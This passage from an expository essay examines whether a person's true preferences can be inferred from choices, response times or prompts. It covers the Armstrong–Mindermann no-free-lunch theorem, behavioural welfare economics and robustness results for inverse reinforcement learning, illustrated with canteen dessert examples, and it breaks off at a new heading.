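In the dessert model, a prompt that makes deliberation more frequent without affecting impulse has the opposite effect to a hurried lunch. If cake's share falls from 60% to 40% with the prompt, the person must prefer fruit. Since that share is (1 − α) × c for a fruit-lover, the prompt must have cut the number of impulsive choices by a third. The observer still could not tell whether α had risen from 0.25 to 0.5 or from 0.04 to 0.36. A prompt that always produced deliberation would remove this uncertainty, because every choice made with it would be deliberate.

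Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, asks what can be inferred from choices made before and after a prompt. The prompt gives no new information but draws attention to one known consequence, such as the moral one. One of his examples is a household that can afford either a newer car or a larger donation to charity.

The central assumption is that the prompt need not change someone's choice between two options, but if it does, the new choice must be better in the respect that the prompt emphasised. From this, Ertemel derives exactly which rankings the person could have after the prompt.

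Suppose someone normally ranks cake above pie and pie above fruit, and a canteen sign reminds them about health. They believe that fruit is the healthiest of the three and pie the least healthy. The sign can't make them choose pie over cake, because they already prefer cake and it is also healthier. Fruit may move up past pie, or past both. This leaves three of the six possible rankings:

- cake, pie, fruit
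- cake, fruit, pie
- fruit, cake, pie

If the person then takes fruit when the only alternative is pie, that choice rules out the first ranking. The observer still doesn't know whether the person would take fruit over cake. If the person ever chose pie from the full menu after seeing the sign, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

Ertemel also considers a series of prompts that put increasing emphasis on the same consequence. Once a person abandons an option, they should not return to it as the emphasis increases. The model does not fit someone who switches from cake to fruit after a mild reminder and then, perhaps out of annoyance, back to cake after a stronger one. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody has yet tested these predictions on real people's choices.

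The theory explains why a prompt may change the preference it is meant to measure. A sign about health can move choices only towards healthier food. If the canteen instead asked people to think about how much they would enjoy their lunch, the same reasoning would allow cake to become more popular and fruit less so. People would have paused to think in both cases, but their choices could differ. Ertemel therefore does not treat a revised choice as a corrected mistake.

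A pause with no message avoids steering people in this way, but it makes them wait, and some of those who turn back may have wanted only a quick look that was not worth the wait. An experimenter could account for this effect by making everyone wait equally long and randomly varying what they see in the meantime. If a neutral question, such as "Do you still want to open this?", made more people turn back than a blank screen did, the delay alone could not explain the difference. The experimenter would still have to assume that people did not take the question as disapproval.

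### How long a choice takes

Response times are attractive because a platform can record them without interrupting anyone. If impulse is fast and deliberation slow, a slow choice is more likely to be deliberate. Suppose that 80% of deliberate dessert choices take more than two seconds, but only 20% of impulsive ones do. The fruit-lover and the cake-lover from the original example, who both take cake on 60% of days, are then easy to tell apart:

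| | Cake among fast choices | Cake among slow choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit-lover (α = 0.25, c = 0.80) | 74% | 34% |
| Cake-lover (α = 0.20, c = 0.50) | 53% | 75% |

But people also decide quickly when a choice is easy. Psychologists often describe decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for the options accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Let D be the average speed at which evidence builds up for the preferred option, and H the amount needed for a decision. With the noise set to a standard level and no initial leaning towards either option, the chance of choosing the preferred option is

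P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2HD))

and the average time to decide is

T = (H/D) × (2P − 1)

Three people show what response times add:

| | Speed of evidence D | Threshold H | Chooses preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Milder preference, more cautious | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 |
| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |

The first two people choose identically, because P depends only on the product of H and D, but their response times differ. The times therefore improve identification, but only by separating the strength of a preference from the caution with which a person acts on it. All three people use the same process, and none has an impulse component. The third is the fastest because they have the clearest preference.

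The dessert data are ambiguous in the same way, because someone who deliberates every day could show the same pattern as the fruit-lover who gives in to impulse. This person might find the decision easy on 65 days out of 100, quickly taking cake on 48 of them and fruit on 17. On the other 35 days they are torn, think for longer, and take cake 12 times. They therefore take cake in 74% of fast choices and 34% of slow ones, just as the fruit-lover does. An observer who labelled their fast choices impulsive would be discounting the days when they were surest of what they wanted.

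One remedy is to set the time limit at random instead of recording how long people happen to take. Easy and difficult days would then be equally common among hurried and unhurried choices, so a difference between the two groups would have to come from the hurry. But the observer would still need to know whether hurry reduces deliberation or makes people settle for less evidence in a single process, which in the drift-diffusion model means a lower threshold H. A lower threshold brings choices closer to an even split, so someone who usually prefers fruit would choose cake more often when hurried, even with no impulse towards cake.

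## Why behaviour alone cannot say which preference is the true one

Each kind of data so far has required an assumption that cannot be tested with that data. For example, an advance choice shows what someone wants on reflection only if they reflect more when choosing in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even a complete record of behaviour does not remove the need for such assumptions.

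### Wants, and a way of acting on them

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two functions. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and all of the person's good sense, biases and lapses belong to it. An observer sees neither function, only the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with the behaviour if

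p(R) = π

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer R from π. As in Koopmans' thought experiment, the observer here knows π exactly, so there is no sampling error.

An office worker orders a dessert from the canteen a week ahead and can change it at the counter. Every week they order fruit and then swap it for cake. Two different pairs of R and planner produce this policy. One natural explanation is that the worker wants fruit but gives in to temptation. R is then 1 for fruit and 0 for cake, and the planner's rule is to order the dessert with the higher R but take cake at the counter whatever R is. Another explanation is that the worker wants cake but orders fruit for show, perhaps because colleagues can see the order list. R is then 0 for fruit and 1 for cake, and the planner's rule is to order fruit whatever R is but take the dessert with the higher R at the counter.

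Earlier work had identified two milder ambiguities. One is the scale of the rewards, which is harmless because doubling every reward does not change which action is best. The other is that behaviour in a single environment can fit several rewards, but an observer can resolve this by watching a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between temptation and show arises because the person may be irrational, and watching them in more environments may not resolve it.

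### Any reward fits any behaviour

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward. Then p(R) = π.

The observer therefore cannot rule out a single reward function. The worker may want fruit, want cake, or want both equally, and the same planner covers every case. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three extreme pairs, which they call degenerate:

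| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Orders fruit and takes cake, whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for ordering fruit and for taking cake at the counter, 0 for the other two actions | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for ordering fruit and for taking cake at the counter, 0 for the other two actions | Picks the action with the lowest reward |

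All three pairs fit the worker's behaviour perfectly, even though the worker has no preferences in the first, gets exactly what they want in both situations in the second, and always does the worst thing possible by their own standard in the third.

An observer might hope that probabilities would help where logic does not. The probability of the behaviour, given a reward, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

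where the sum runs over all planners. Without the probabilities P(p), the formula has no value. Suppose that only two rewards are possible, a preference for fruit and a preference for cake. With two situations and two desserts there are four policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Four of these turn a preference for fruit into the observed behaviour, and four turn a preference for cake into it. If the observer considers all 16 equally likely, the behaviour has a probability of 1/4 under either preference and is no evidence for one over the other.

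Acting without knowing the worker's true preference can leave them worse off. Suppose the canteen must serve the worker one of two desserts, and they may value either one at 1 and the other at −1. Whichever dessert it serves, the worker may lose 2 units. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 in either case, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

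Asking the worker what they want does not avoid the theorem, because an answer is also behaviour. A complete policy includes what they would write in a survey and whether they would sigh over the cake. "I wish I had kept the fruit" may be a sincere report, or it may be what people in that office say when they eat cake. The planner that produces the worker's choices regardless of the reward can also produce their answers.

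The same trade-off appears in narrower models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons that people make when they help to train language models by picking the better of two answers. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of picking i over j is

ℓ = η + β(vᵢ − vⱼ)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the values on reflection, β is the attention the person gives to the difference, and η is a default pull towards one option, such as a liking for longer answers. For someone who picks cake over fruit 60% of the time, ℓ is about 0.41. If β is 1, this person could value cake 1 unit more and have a default pull of 0.59 towards fruit, or value fruit 1 unit more and have a default pull of 1.41 towards cake. Any other values would fit equally well with a suitable default. Xing notes that neither a larger model nor more comparisons can resolve this. If the observer could assume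 there were no defaults, they could tell from the majority choice which option the person values more, but not by how much.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often face a similar excess of explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, we draw the line. This preference for the simplest explanation that fits is called Occam's razor. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule them out.

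Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Take any pair (p, R) that is compatible with the behaviour. A program for the pair becomes a program for the behaviour if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits

A program for the behaviour in turn becomes a program for the indifferent pair if we add an instruction to ignore the reward, and set the reward to zero:

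K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + a few bits

Together these imply that no compatible pair, including the true one, is more than a few bits simpler than the indifferent pair. Similar steps give the same result for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The argument also yields a pair with exactly the opposite reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Then

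(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Applying this to the temptation explanation gives a worker who wants to avoid fruit, always orders the dessert they want less, and takes cake at the counter regardless. Changing two signs turns a program for one explanation into a program for the other, so the two programs have nearly the same length. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think that the worker likes fruit rather than dislikes it.

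These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an enormous one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, one in which steps such as running a planner or changing a sign take few bits. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Occam's razor still doesn't identify the true pair if we count a program's running time as well as its length, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs their argument needs the extra assumption that planners can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

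A more serious gap in the argument is that an explanation within a few bits of the simplest need not be the simplest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 20-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a million times as probable as the longer one. To show that the razor would yield a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann need the reasonable pair, the one that people would accept as a fair account of the worker's wants and lapses, to be clearly longer. They conjecture that it is and support this informally.

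Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains information that the behaviour lacks, namely how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In the greedy pair this shortfall is always zero, whereas a reasonable pair has to give its size for each choice. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how large the error was for each person and why it seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about such errors also differ between cultures and individuals, and even the order of questions can change a person's judgement of their own values.

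NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer called the assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, and pointed out that if the "few bits" were many, the degenerate pairs would be only a few among a vast number of equally simple ones. The authors' reply on the assumption convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score but still saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that any reward fits any behaviour, given earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

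Critics have since objected that a complex explanation can still be the shortest one. If people really do pursue goals imperfectly, then a program that encodes the goals and the imperfections may be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. The inequalities above don't exclude this. Critics also argue that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor in physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists everything that happens. That comparison is less persuasive, because physicists mostly want to predict events, including the results of experiments they have not yet run. The observer in this problem can already predict everything the worker will do, but still needs to find out whether to hide the cake.

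The conjecture therefore remains open, but the opposite reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the reasonable pair were the shortest of all, its reversed version would be only a few bits longer. That small difference could come from how the language handles minus signs, which has nothing to do with the worker.

### How the positive theorems escape

The earlier theorems, which recover two components from behaviour, are consistent with this result because they don't allow every planner. Agarwal and colleagues consider only people whose visits trigger further visits through two exponential effects. Masatlioglu and Vu consider only people who either follow a fixed ranking or choose by Luce's rule, with a constant chance of each. With so few planners allowed, it is possible to identify one description from the data.

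In general, if P₀ is the set of planners that the observer is willing to consider, the rewards that remain possible are

{R : p(R) = π for some p in P₀}

If P₀ contains every planner, every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour. If P₀ contains the reverse of each of its planners, the negative of every compatible reward is also compatible. A useful assumption about planners must therefore distinguish pursuing one's wants from acting against them.

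The observer might assume that the office worker's orders follow preference, whatever happens at the counter. Only 4 of the 16 planners satisfy this assumption. Two of them produce the observed behaviour from a preference for fruit, and none produces it from a preference for cake, so the worker must prefer fruit. But if the observer assumes that choices at the counter follow preference, then by the same count the worker must prefer cake. Both derivations are valid, and both models fit the behaviour perfectly.

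Estimation can recover the two parts of the worker's behaviour, a habit of ordering fruit and a habit of taking cake, but deciding which one is the preference requires a further rule. In the return-time model, the preference is the slower component, and in the menu model it is the more consistent one. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as rational and cannot come from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Armstrong writes in *Other versions of No Free Lunch in value learning* that no simple definition can tell a bias from a preference "unless it connects with human judgement".

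Sometimes such an assumption is hard to dispute. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a game. An analyst can set the server's reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, then use the server's choices to study the server's beliefs. In other settings, a wrong assumption leads to wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. However, some predictions about new circumstances hold under all the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour, and an analyst who needs only those predictions does not have to choose between the rewards.

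What experiments can reveal also depends on which planners the observer allows. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model people who repeatedly choose among options and learn which ones succeed. Suppose option A succeeds 80% of the time and option B 40%, but the person mistakes success for failure, or failure for success, four times in five. They then perceive success rates of 32% for A and 56% for B. Biechy and colleagues prove that this person's choices have the same distribution as those of an unbiased person for whom the true rates are 32% and 56%, if both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule.

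A different bias is the tendency to dismiss bad results more readily the more confident one is. An observer can detect it by intervening to make a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased person who is confident enough carries on. After enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two apart almost perfectly. But the proof assumes that both people care only about success. An unbiased person who enjoyed the option for its own sake would also carry on, and the test would count them as biased.

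Evidence from inside the head also needs interpretation before it can show what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and judge from his manner that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could read it and see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. Activity in a human brain has no such names, so someone would have to decide which activity represents wanting.

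Armstrong argues in *Is my result wrong* that people can read each other's wishes with some success, despite the theorem, because they share many assumptions about one another, and behaviour does reveal preferences given those assumptions. He expects the shared assumptions to fail for unusual minds, such as people who have radically modified themselves, and notes that they vary somewhat between people and cultures. In *Figuring out what Alice wants* he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could copy the assumptions people already make.

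A commenter on that post objects that the methods people use to infer preferences are as unidentifiable as the preferences themselves. To learn how a colleague judges the office worker, a machine would have to observe the colleague's judgements and decide which of them were mistakes. The objection is logically correct. In practice, researchers could adopt the judgements most people agree on and leave the rest undecided, but that would be another normative choice and would help least where people disagree.

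### Three positions on what the worker really prefers

Behaviour doesn't show which preference is the true one, so people have to argue for a rule. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to count the long-run self as the real one, though they acknowledge that a person could also be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. By their rule, the office worker prefers fruit, and the canteen would help by making the swap harder.

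The rule is most convincing when the long-run self takes precautions. If the worker asked the canteen to refuse any swap and renewed the request every month, it would be odd to insist that they really wanted the cake. But the rule assumes that each person has only one long-run self. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, employees choosing a week ahead were more likely to pick fruit when they had recently eaten. If the worker would order fruit after lunch but cake late in the afternoon, both orders are long-run plans, and the rule does not determine which to follow.

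In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid choosing between selves. They propose to rank option x above option y, written x P\* y, if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available. P\* never overrules a choice, and they prove that it is the most discriminating criterion with this property, but it leaves many options unranked. The worker chooses fruit over cake when ordering and cake over fruit at the counter, so P\* does not rank the two. If the worker never chooses pie when either fruit or cake is available, P\* ranks both above pie, and the canteen could drop the pie without hurting the worker.

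To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel would set aside suspect choices, which are those made in conditions that impair a person's ability to notice or process information or to carry out a plan. Suppose the order form came with fruit already ticked, and the worker could not say afterwards what they had ordered. The order would then be suspect, and the choice of cake would still count. This improves on assuming that choices made in advance are always the better guide, because the evidence of inattention does not depend on which dessert is better for the worker.

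The third kind of impairment is more of a problem. An analyst who sets aside the choice at the counter because the worker failed to carry out their plan must already believe that the plan was what the worker wanted. If the worker had changed their mind, there would have been no failure. The criterion therefore works well for mistakes about facts, but it can't settle a conflict between impulse and reflection, because the analyst would have to know already which preference is the true one.

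Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that one preference is always the true one. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats people as rational agents trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to work out what the agent would choose if the shell worked properly. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, where it is safe to assume that customers want the cheapest supplier. But in one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but nothing shows whether the first price was too high or the second too low.

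Their central thought experiment concerns Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently on the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake is. He may still be unable to work out which is better overall, because there may be no correct rate at which to trade health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he feels the same inclination as Joe towards the more prominent dessert, and violates no principle of reasoning by acting on it. In that case, removing all of Joe's errors would not uncover a stable preference. If consistency required SuperReasoner to have one, he would have to invent it, and the invented preference would not be evidence of what Joe prefers.

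Equating the inner agent with System 2 does not solve this. Psychologists who distinguish the two systems generally think that System 2, the slow one, evolved later and assists the fast one when it runs into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect a system with that role to have complete and coherent preferences of its own.

They would say that all we know about the office worker is that the worker orders fruit and then takes cake. They allow economists to fill gaps for practical purposes, which they call regularisation. The canteen could plan for the worker as a fruit-eater, as long as it did not claim to have discovered a hidden truth or to be correcting an error. They also suggest judging policies by whether they respect people's choices, without asking what preferences lie behind those choices. The canteen would then keep both desserts and the right to swap. Bernheim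 (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, replies to Sugden's later criticisms and argues that an opportunity-based approach has its own limitations.

The SuperReasoner example shows only that a person can lack a settled preference. A worker who regrets the cake every week and asks the canteen to refuse the swap is not in Joe's position. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). On the structural account, purifying someone's preferences means making them coherent, which doesn't require an inner agent who already holds the purified preferences. But the worker's attitudes may become coherent in more than one way, since they could either give up the cake or stop ordering fruit.

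On a more radical view, preferences do not cause behaviour. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people act by completing patterns learned from their memories and social surroundings, and their preferences are a product of that process. The theory is meant to reproduce all the behaviour that preference-based theories explain. It is similar to the indifferent pair, in which the reward is zero and the planner alone produces the behaviour, but it is proposed seriously. If the theory is right, the worker orders fruit on the form and takes cake at the counter because that is what people like them do in each setting. Asking which dessert they really prefer might then help create the preference that the question was meant to discover.

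### Impulses that express values, and reasons made up afterwards

The long-run rule also assumes that people's deliberation reflects what they care about. Suppose the worker orders fruit because of a manager's remarks about healthy eating, and has since thought of several good reasons for it. On the day, a colleague has a birthday, and the worker takes a slice of cake without thinking, because they are fond of the colleague and want to join in. The impulse expresses something the worker values, and the deliberation is rationalisation, the invention of respectable reasons for a choice with other causes.

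Kleinberg and colleagues point out that moreish content can also be good for a user, but in their model this requires System 2 to value the content too. Their point does not cover the birthday case, because the worker's System 2 favours the fruit on the day of the order.

Even careful reflection can partly invent a preference. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who at first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated the axioms of his own theory of rational choice. Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered lottery tickets, asked himself a third question whose answer he felt surer of, and reversed his second preference, feeling that he had corrected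 an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with his procedure, but no reason to think it led to the uniquely correct answer. A different third question might have led him to reverse the first preference instead.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion handles the birthday case somewhat better than the long-run rule, because it does not favour the fruit order over the slice of cake. It could favour one only with evidence that something had impaired the other choice, and pressure from a manager does not obviously impair attention or information. Infante and colleagues would leave the worker free to take the cake, as they would on any other day. That suits the worker who is fond of a colleague, but it does not help the one who eats cake every week and regrets it. If both workers order fruit and take cake, a canteen with only those records cannot tell them apart.

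## Learning values with an imperfect model of human error

The canteen's records were openly ambiguous, but a machine that learns what people want from what they do usually has one built-in model of human error, so it reaches a definite answer. That model is bound to be wrong in places, because a correct one would require a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is whether a roughly correct model leads to roughly correct inferences about preferences.

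### The usual model of error

Inverse reinforcement learning is used mainly to train robots to copy experts and to build systems that serve people. For copying, the inferred rewards only have to make the robot perform well, even if they differ from the expert's own. The second use requires inferring the rewards people actually have, which is much harder.

To work back from behaviour to rewards, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, a rule for what a person with given rewards would do. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action. A more forgiving one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people take better actions more often:

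chance of action a = exp(κ × Q(a)) / (the sum of exp(κ × Q(b)) over all available actions b)

Q(a) is the total reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, with each further step discounted by δ. The number κ measures how consistently the person chooses. They choose at random when κ is zero and almost always take the best action when it is very high. A third standard model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people give up some reward to avoid plans that depend on getting everything right. For example, they might take a direct train when a route with two changes would be slightly faster.

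Impulse pushes people toward particular options, but all three models treat mistakes as having no direction of their own. The fruit-lover in the earlier example takes cake on 60% of days because impulse usually leads there. With κ = 1, noisy rationality implies that this person values cake 0.41 more than fruit, and it implies the same for the cake-lover with the same record.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

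Some ambiguity about the rewards remains even when the model of human error is right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on earlier proofs that, under noisy rationality and maximal causal entropy, exactly two kinds of change to the rewards do not change behaviour.

One of them, potential shaping, moves reward through time:

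R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ can assign any number to each state. Whatever a person gains from the change at one step, they lose at the next, plus exactly enough to offset their discounting.

Suppose someone decides each evening whether to prepare tomorrow's lunch or go to bed. Preparing it takes 8 units of effort, the lunch is worth 10 units the next day, and δ is 0.9. Preparing lunch is therefore worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, compared with 0 for going to bed, and with κ = 1 the person does it on 73% of evenings. From that percentage we can infer only the total, because an effort of 89 and a lunch worth 100 would also give −89 + 0.9 × 100 = 1.

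The other change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without affecting the average. If a surprise dessert is equally likely to be cake or fruit, a person who values each at 1 will order it as often as one who values cake at 5 and fruit at −3.

Neither change affects how the person would rank complete plans in the same environment, so a machine with the right model learns the right ranking. The model of perfect optimality reveals only which plan is best, not how the others compare. Under any of these models, the hidden differences can matter in a new environment. If the lunch had to marinate for an extra day, preparing it would be worth −8 + 0.81 × 10 = 0.1 with the true rewards, but −89 + 0.81 × 100 = −8 with the alternative ones. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the machine learned the rewards, but that good results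 aren't guaranteed in other environments.

### How far behaviour may depart from the model

To study wrong models, Skalse and Abate distinguish the model f that the machine assumes from the rule g by which the person really acts. If the person's true reward is R\*, the machine observes the behaviour g(R\*) and settles on some reward R_h that would explain it:

f(R_h) = g(R\*)

f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if R_h is always within ε of R\*, f can explain any behaviour g produces, and the ambiguity of f alone never exceeds ε.

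The distance measure first removes differences between two rewards that cannot affect choices, then scales both rewards to the same size and compares them. It runs from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs of rewards.

For noisy rationality, the departures that do no serious harm are those in which the person behaves exactly like a noisily rational person with slightly different rewards. Someone who always acts as though pie were a little better than it is meets this condition. The fruit-lover does not, because their behaviour matches that of a noisily rational person with the opposite ranking, at a distance of 1.

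An error in κ is also harmless. If a person's κ is 1 and the machine assumes 2, it infers rewards half their true size, but their ranking stays the same.

### A small error in the discount factor

They are not, according to a theorem about the discount factor. Take any behavioural model that, like the three standard ones, gives the same behaviour for rewards that differ by potential shaping. Let δ₁ be the discount factor the machine assumes and δ₂ the person's true one, and suppose that actions make at least some difference to what happens next. Then:

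if δ₁ ≠ δ₂, the model with δ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with the model with δ₂, for any ε < 0.5

This holds no matter how close the two factors are or which discount factor one uses to measure the distance. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart, so the guarantee is hardly better than picking a reward at random.

The proof relies on the loan. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with three states, but the lunch example works too. Suppose the person's true discount factor is 0.9, but the machine assumes 0.95. It observes the person preparing lunch on 73% of evenings and infers, correctly, that doing so is worth 1 in total. Under the assumed factor, an effort of 94 and a lunch worth 100 fit perfectly, because −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1. Under the true factor, those rewards make preparing lunch worth −94 + 0.9 × 100 = −4, which implies that the person would be better off in bed. A smaller error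 in the discount factor can cause the same reversal, but the rewards must be larger. If the machine had assumed 0.91, for example, an effort of 454 and a lunch worth 500 would have caused it.

Two features of the example make it less alarming. A machine that kept using a discount factor of 0.95 would still get this decision right, because its two errors cancel. The harm comes when someone combines the inferred rewards with a different discount factor, perhaps a better estimate. Also, nobody values a packed lunch at 500 times the difference that decides whether they make it. If the machine capped the lunch's value at 15, every reward that fitted would make preparing it worth at least 0.25 at the true discount factor, and the ranking would be right.

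Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, in which one bad pair of rewards is enough to destroy robustness. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards could help, as long as the true one stays in the set. The theorem means that a good fit to behaviour does not by itself protect against error, though it does not predict how large errors will typically be. Protection has to come from what the designer already knows about people's rewards.

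A similar theorem covers the machine's errors about what actions lead to. Suppose the surprise dessert is cake half the time and fruit otherwise, but the machine assumes it is cake 60% of the time. The person's orders show that they value the surprise at 1. Under the machine's assumption, rewards of 21 for cake and −29 for fruit are consistent with that value, because 0.6 × 21 − 0.4 × 29 = 1. At the true odds, the same rewards make the surprise worth −4.

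Small errors in describing behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. With κ = 1, someone who values cake 0.01 more than fruit takes it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point can confuse the two. The mistake does almost no harm to people this close to indifferent. But a very erratic chooser, with κ = 0.01, would produce the same percentages with a preference a hundred times as strong, so the same mistake would matter much more.

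### When the model of present bias is exactly right

The obvious response is to improve the model, starting with the best-documented bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines people who discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Hyperbolic discounting is closely related to the β and δ formula and leads people to break their plans in the same way.

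In the gym example, joining has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefit, which comes one step after exercising, is 30. At the outset, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan is attractive. Once the person is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise and doesn't join.

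The naive person's choices can match those of someone who gets 1 unit of pleasure from signing up, dislikes exercise by 1 unit and gains nothing from it. For this second person too, joining is worth 1 and exercising, once they are a member, is worth −1. If both choose noisily with κ = 1, each joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. By a long-run standard that weights all steps equally, the naive person should exercise, for a total gain of 13, and the second person should go home. A machine with a perfect model of their bias could not tell from these choices which of them to encourage to exercise.

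Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. In these environments, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under ordinary exponential discounting. Their theorem allows only one exception, when the long-run discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one. This weight is one half in the gym example.

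The result concerns choices made in one environment, so choices at other distances in time can still help. Suppose each step is a day, and someone offers to book both people a session a week ahead. The booking is worth −16/8 + 30/9, or about 1.3, to the first person and −1/8 to the second. The first would usually accept, and the second would be slightly more likely to decline than to accept.

### Early attempts to model the bias

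Researchers had tried building biases into the models well before these theorems. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wanted to avoid concluding that a daily smoker who wishes to quit simply values smoking. Their program allowed for people who were time-consistent or hyperbolic in their discounting, naive or sophisticated, and well informed or mistaken about which places were open. It calculated the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases from a few observed choices.

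The choices are routes to lunch on a small map. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but ends up eating at a donut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. In the model, both may prefer the cafe, but Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee the temptation, while Beth is sophisticated and plans around it.

In one test, a person ate donuts on two walks and took the long route to the cafe on the third. The program gave a probability of 59% that the person preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 27 of them (54%) also inferred a preference for the cafe. A split that close to even could arise by chance, though they present it as agreement between the program and human judges.

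Their other experiments are more informative about what such inferences require. After being told that the walker knew the area and seeing two earlier walks to the cafe, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 people, without that background, more often explained the routes by mistaken beliefs or by a liking for one particular branch of the donut shop. The program ranked the explanations similarly. These results suggest that people interpret a route as a lapse only if they already have evidence of what the walker wants.

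The program also needed a list of possible biases and a range of plausible values for each parameter. Evans and colleagues judged the program by whether its inferences matched people's, since nobody knew the true preferences of an imaginary walker. They named finding a better standard as a priority.

### Learning the bias from data

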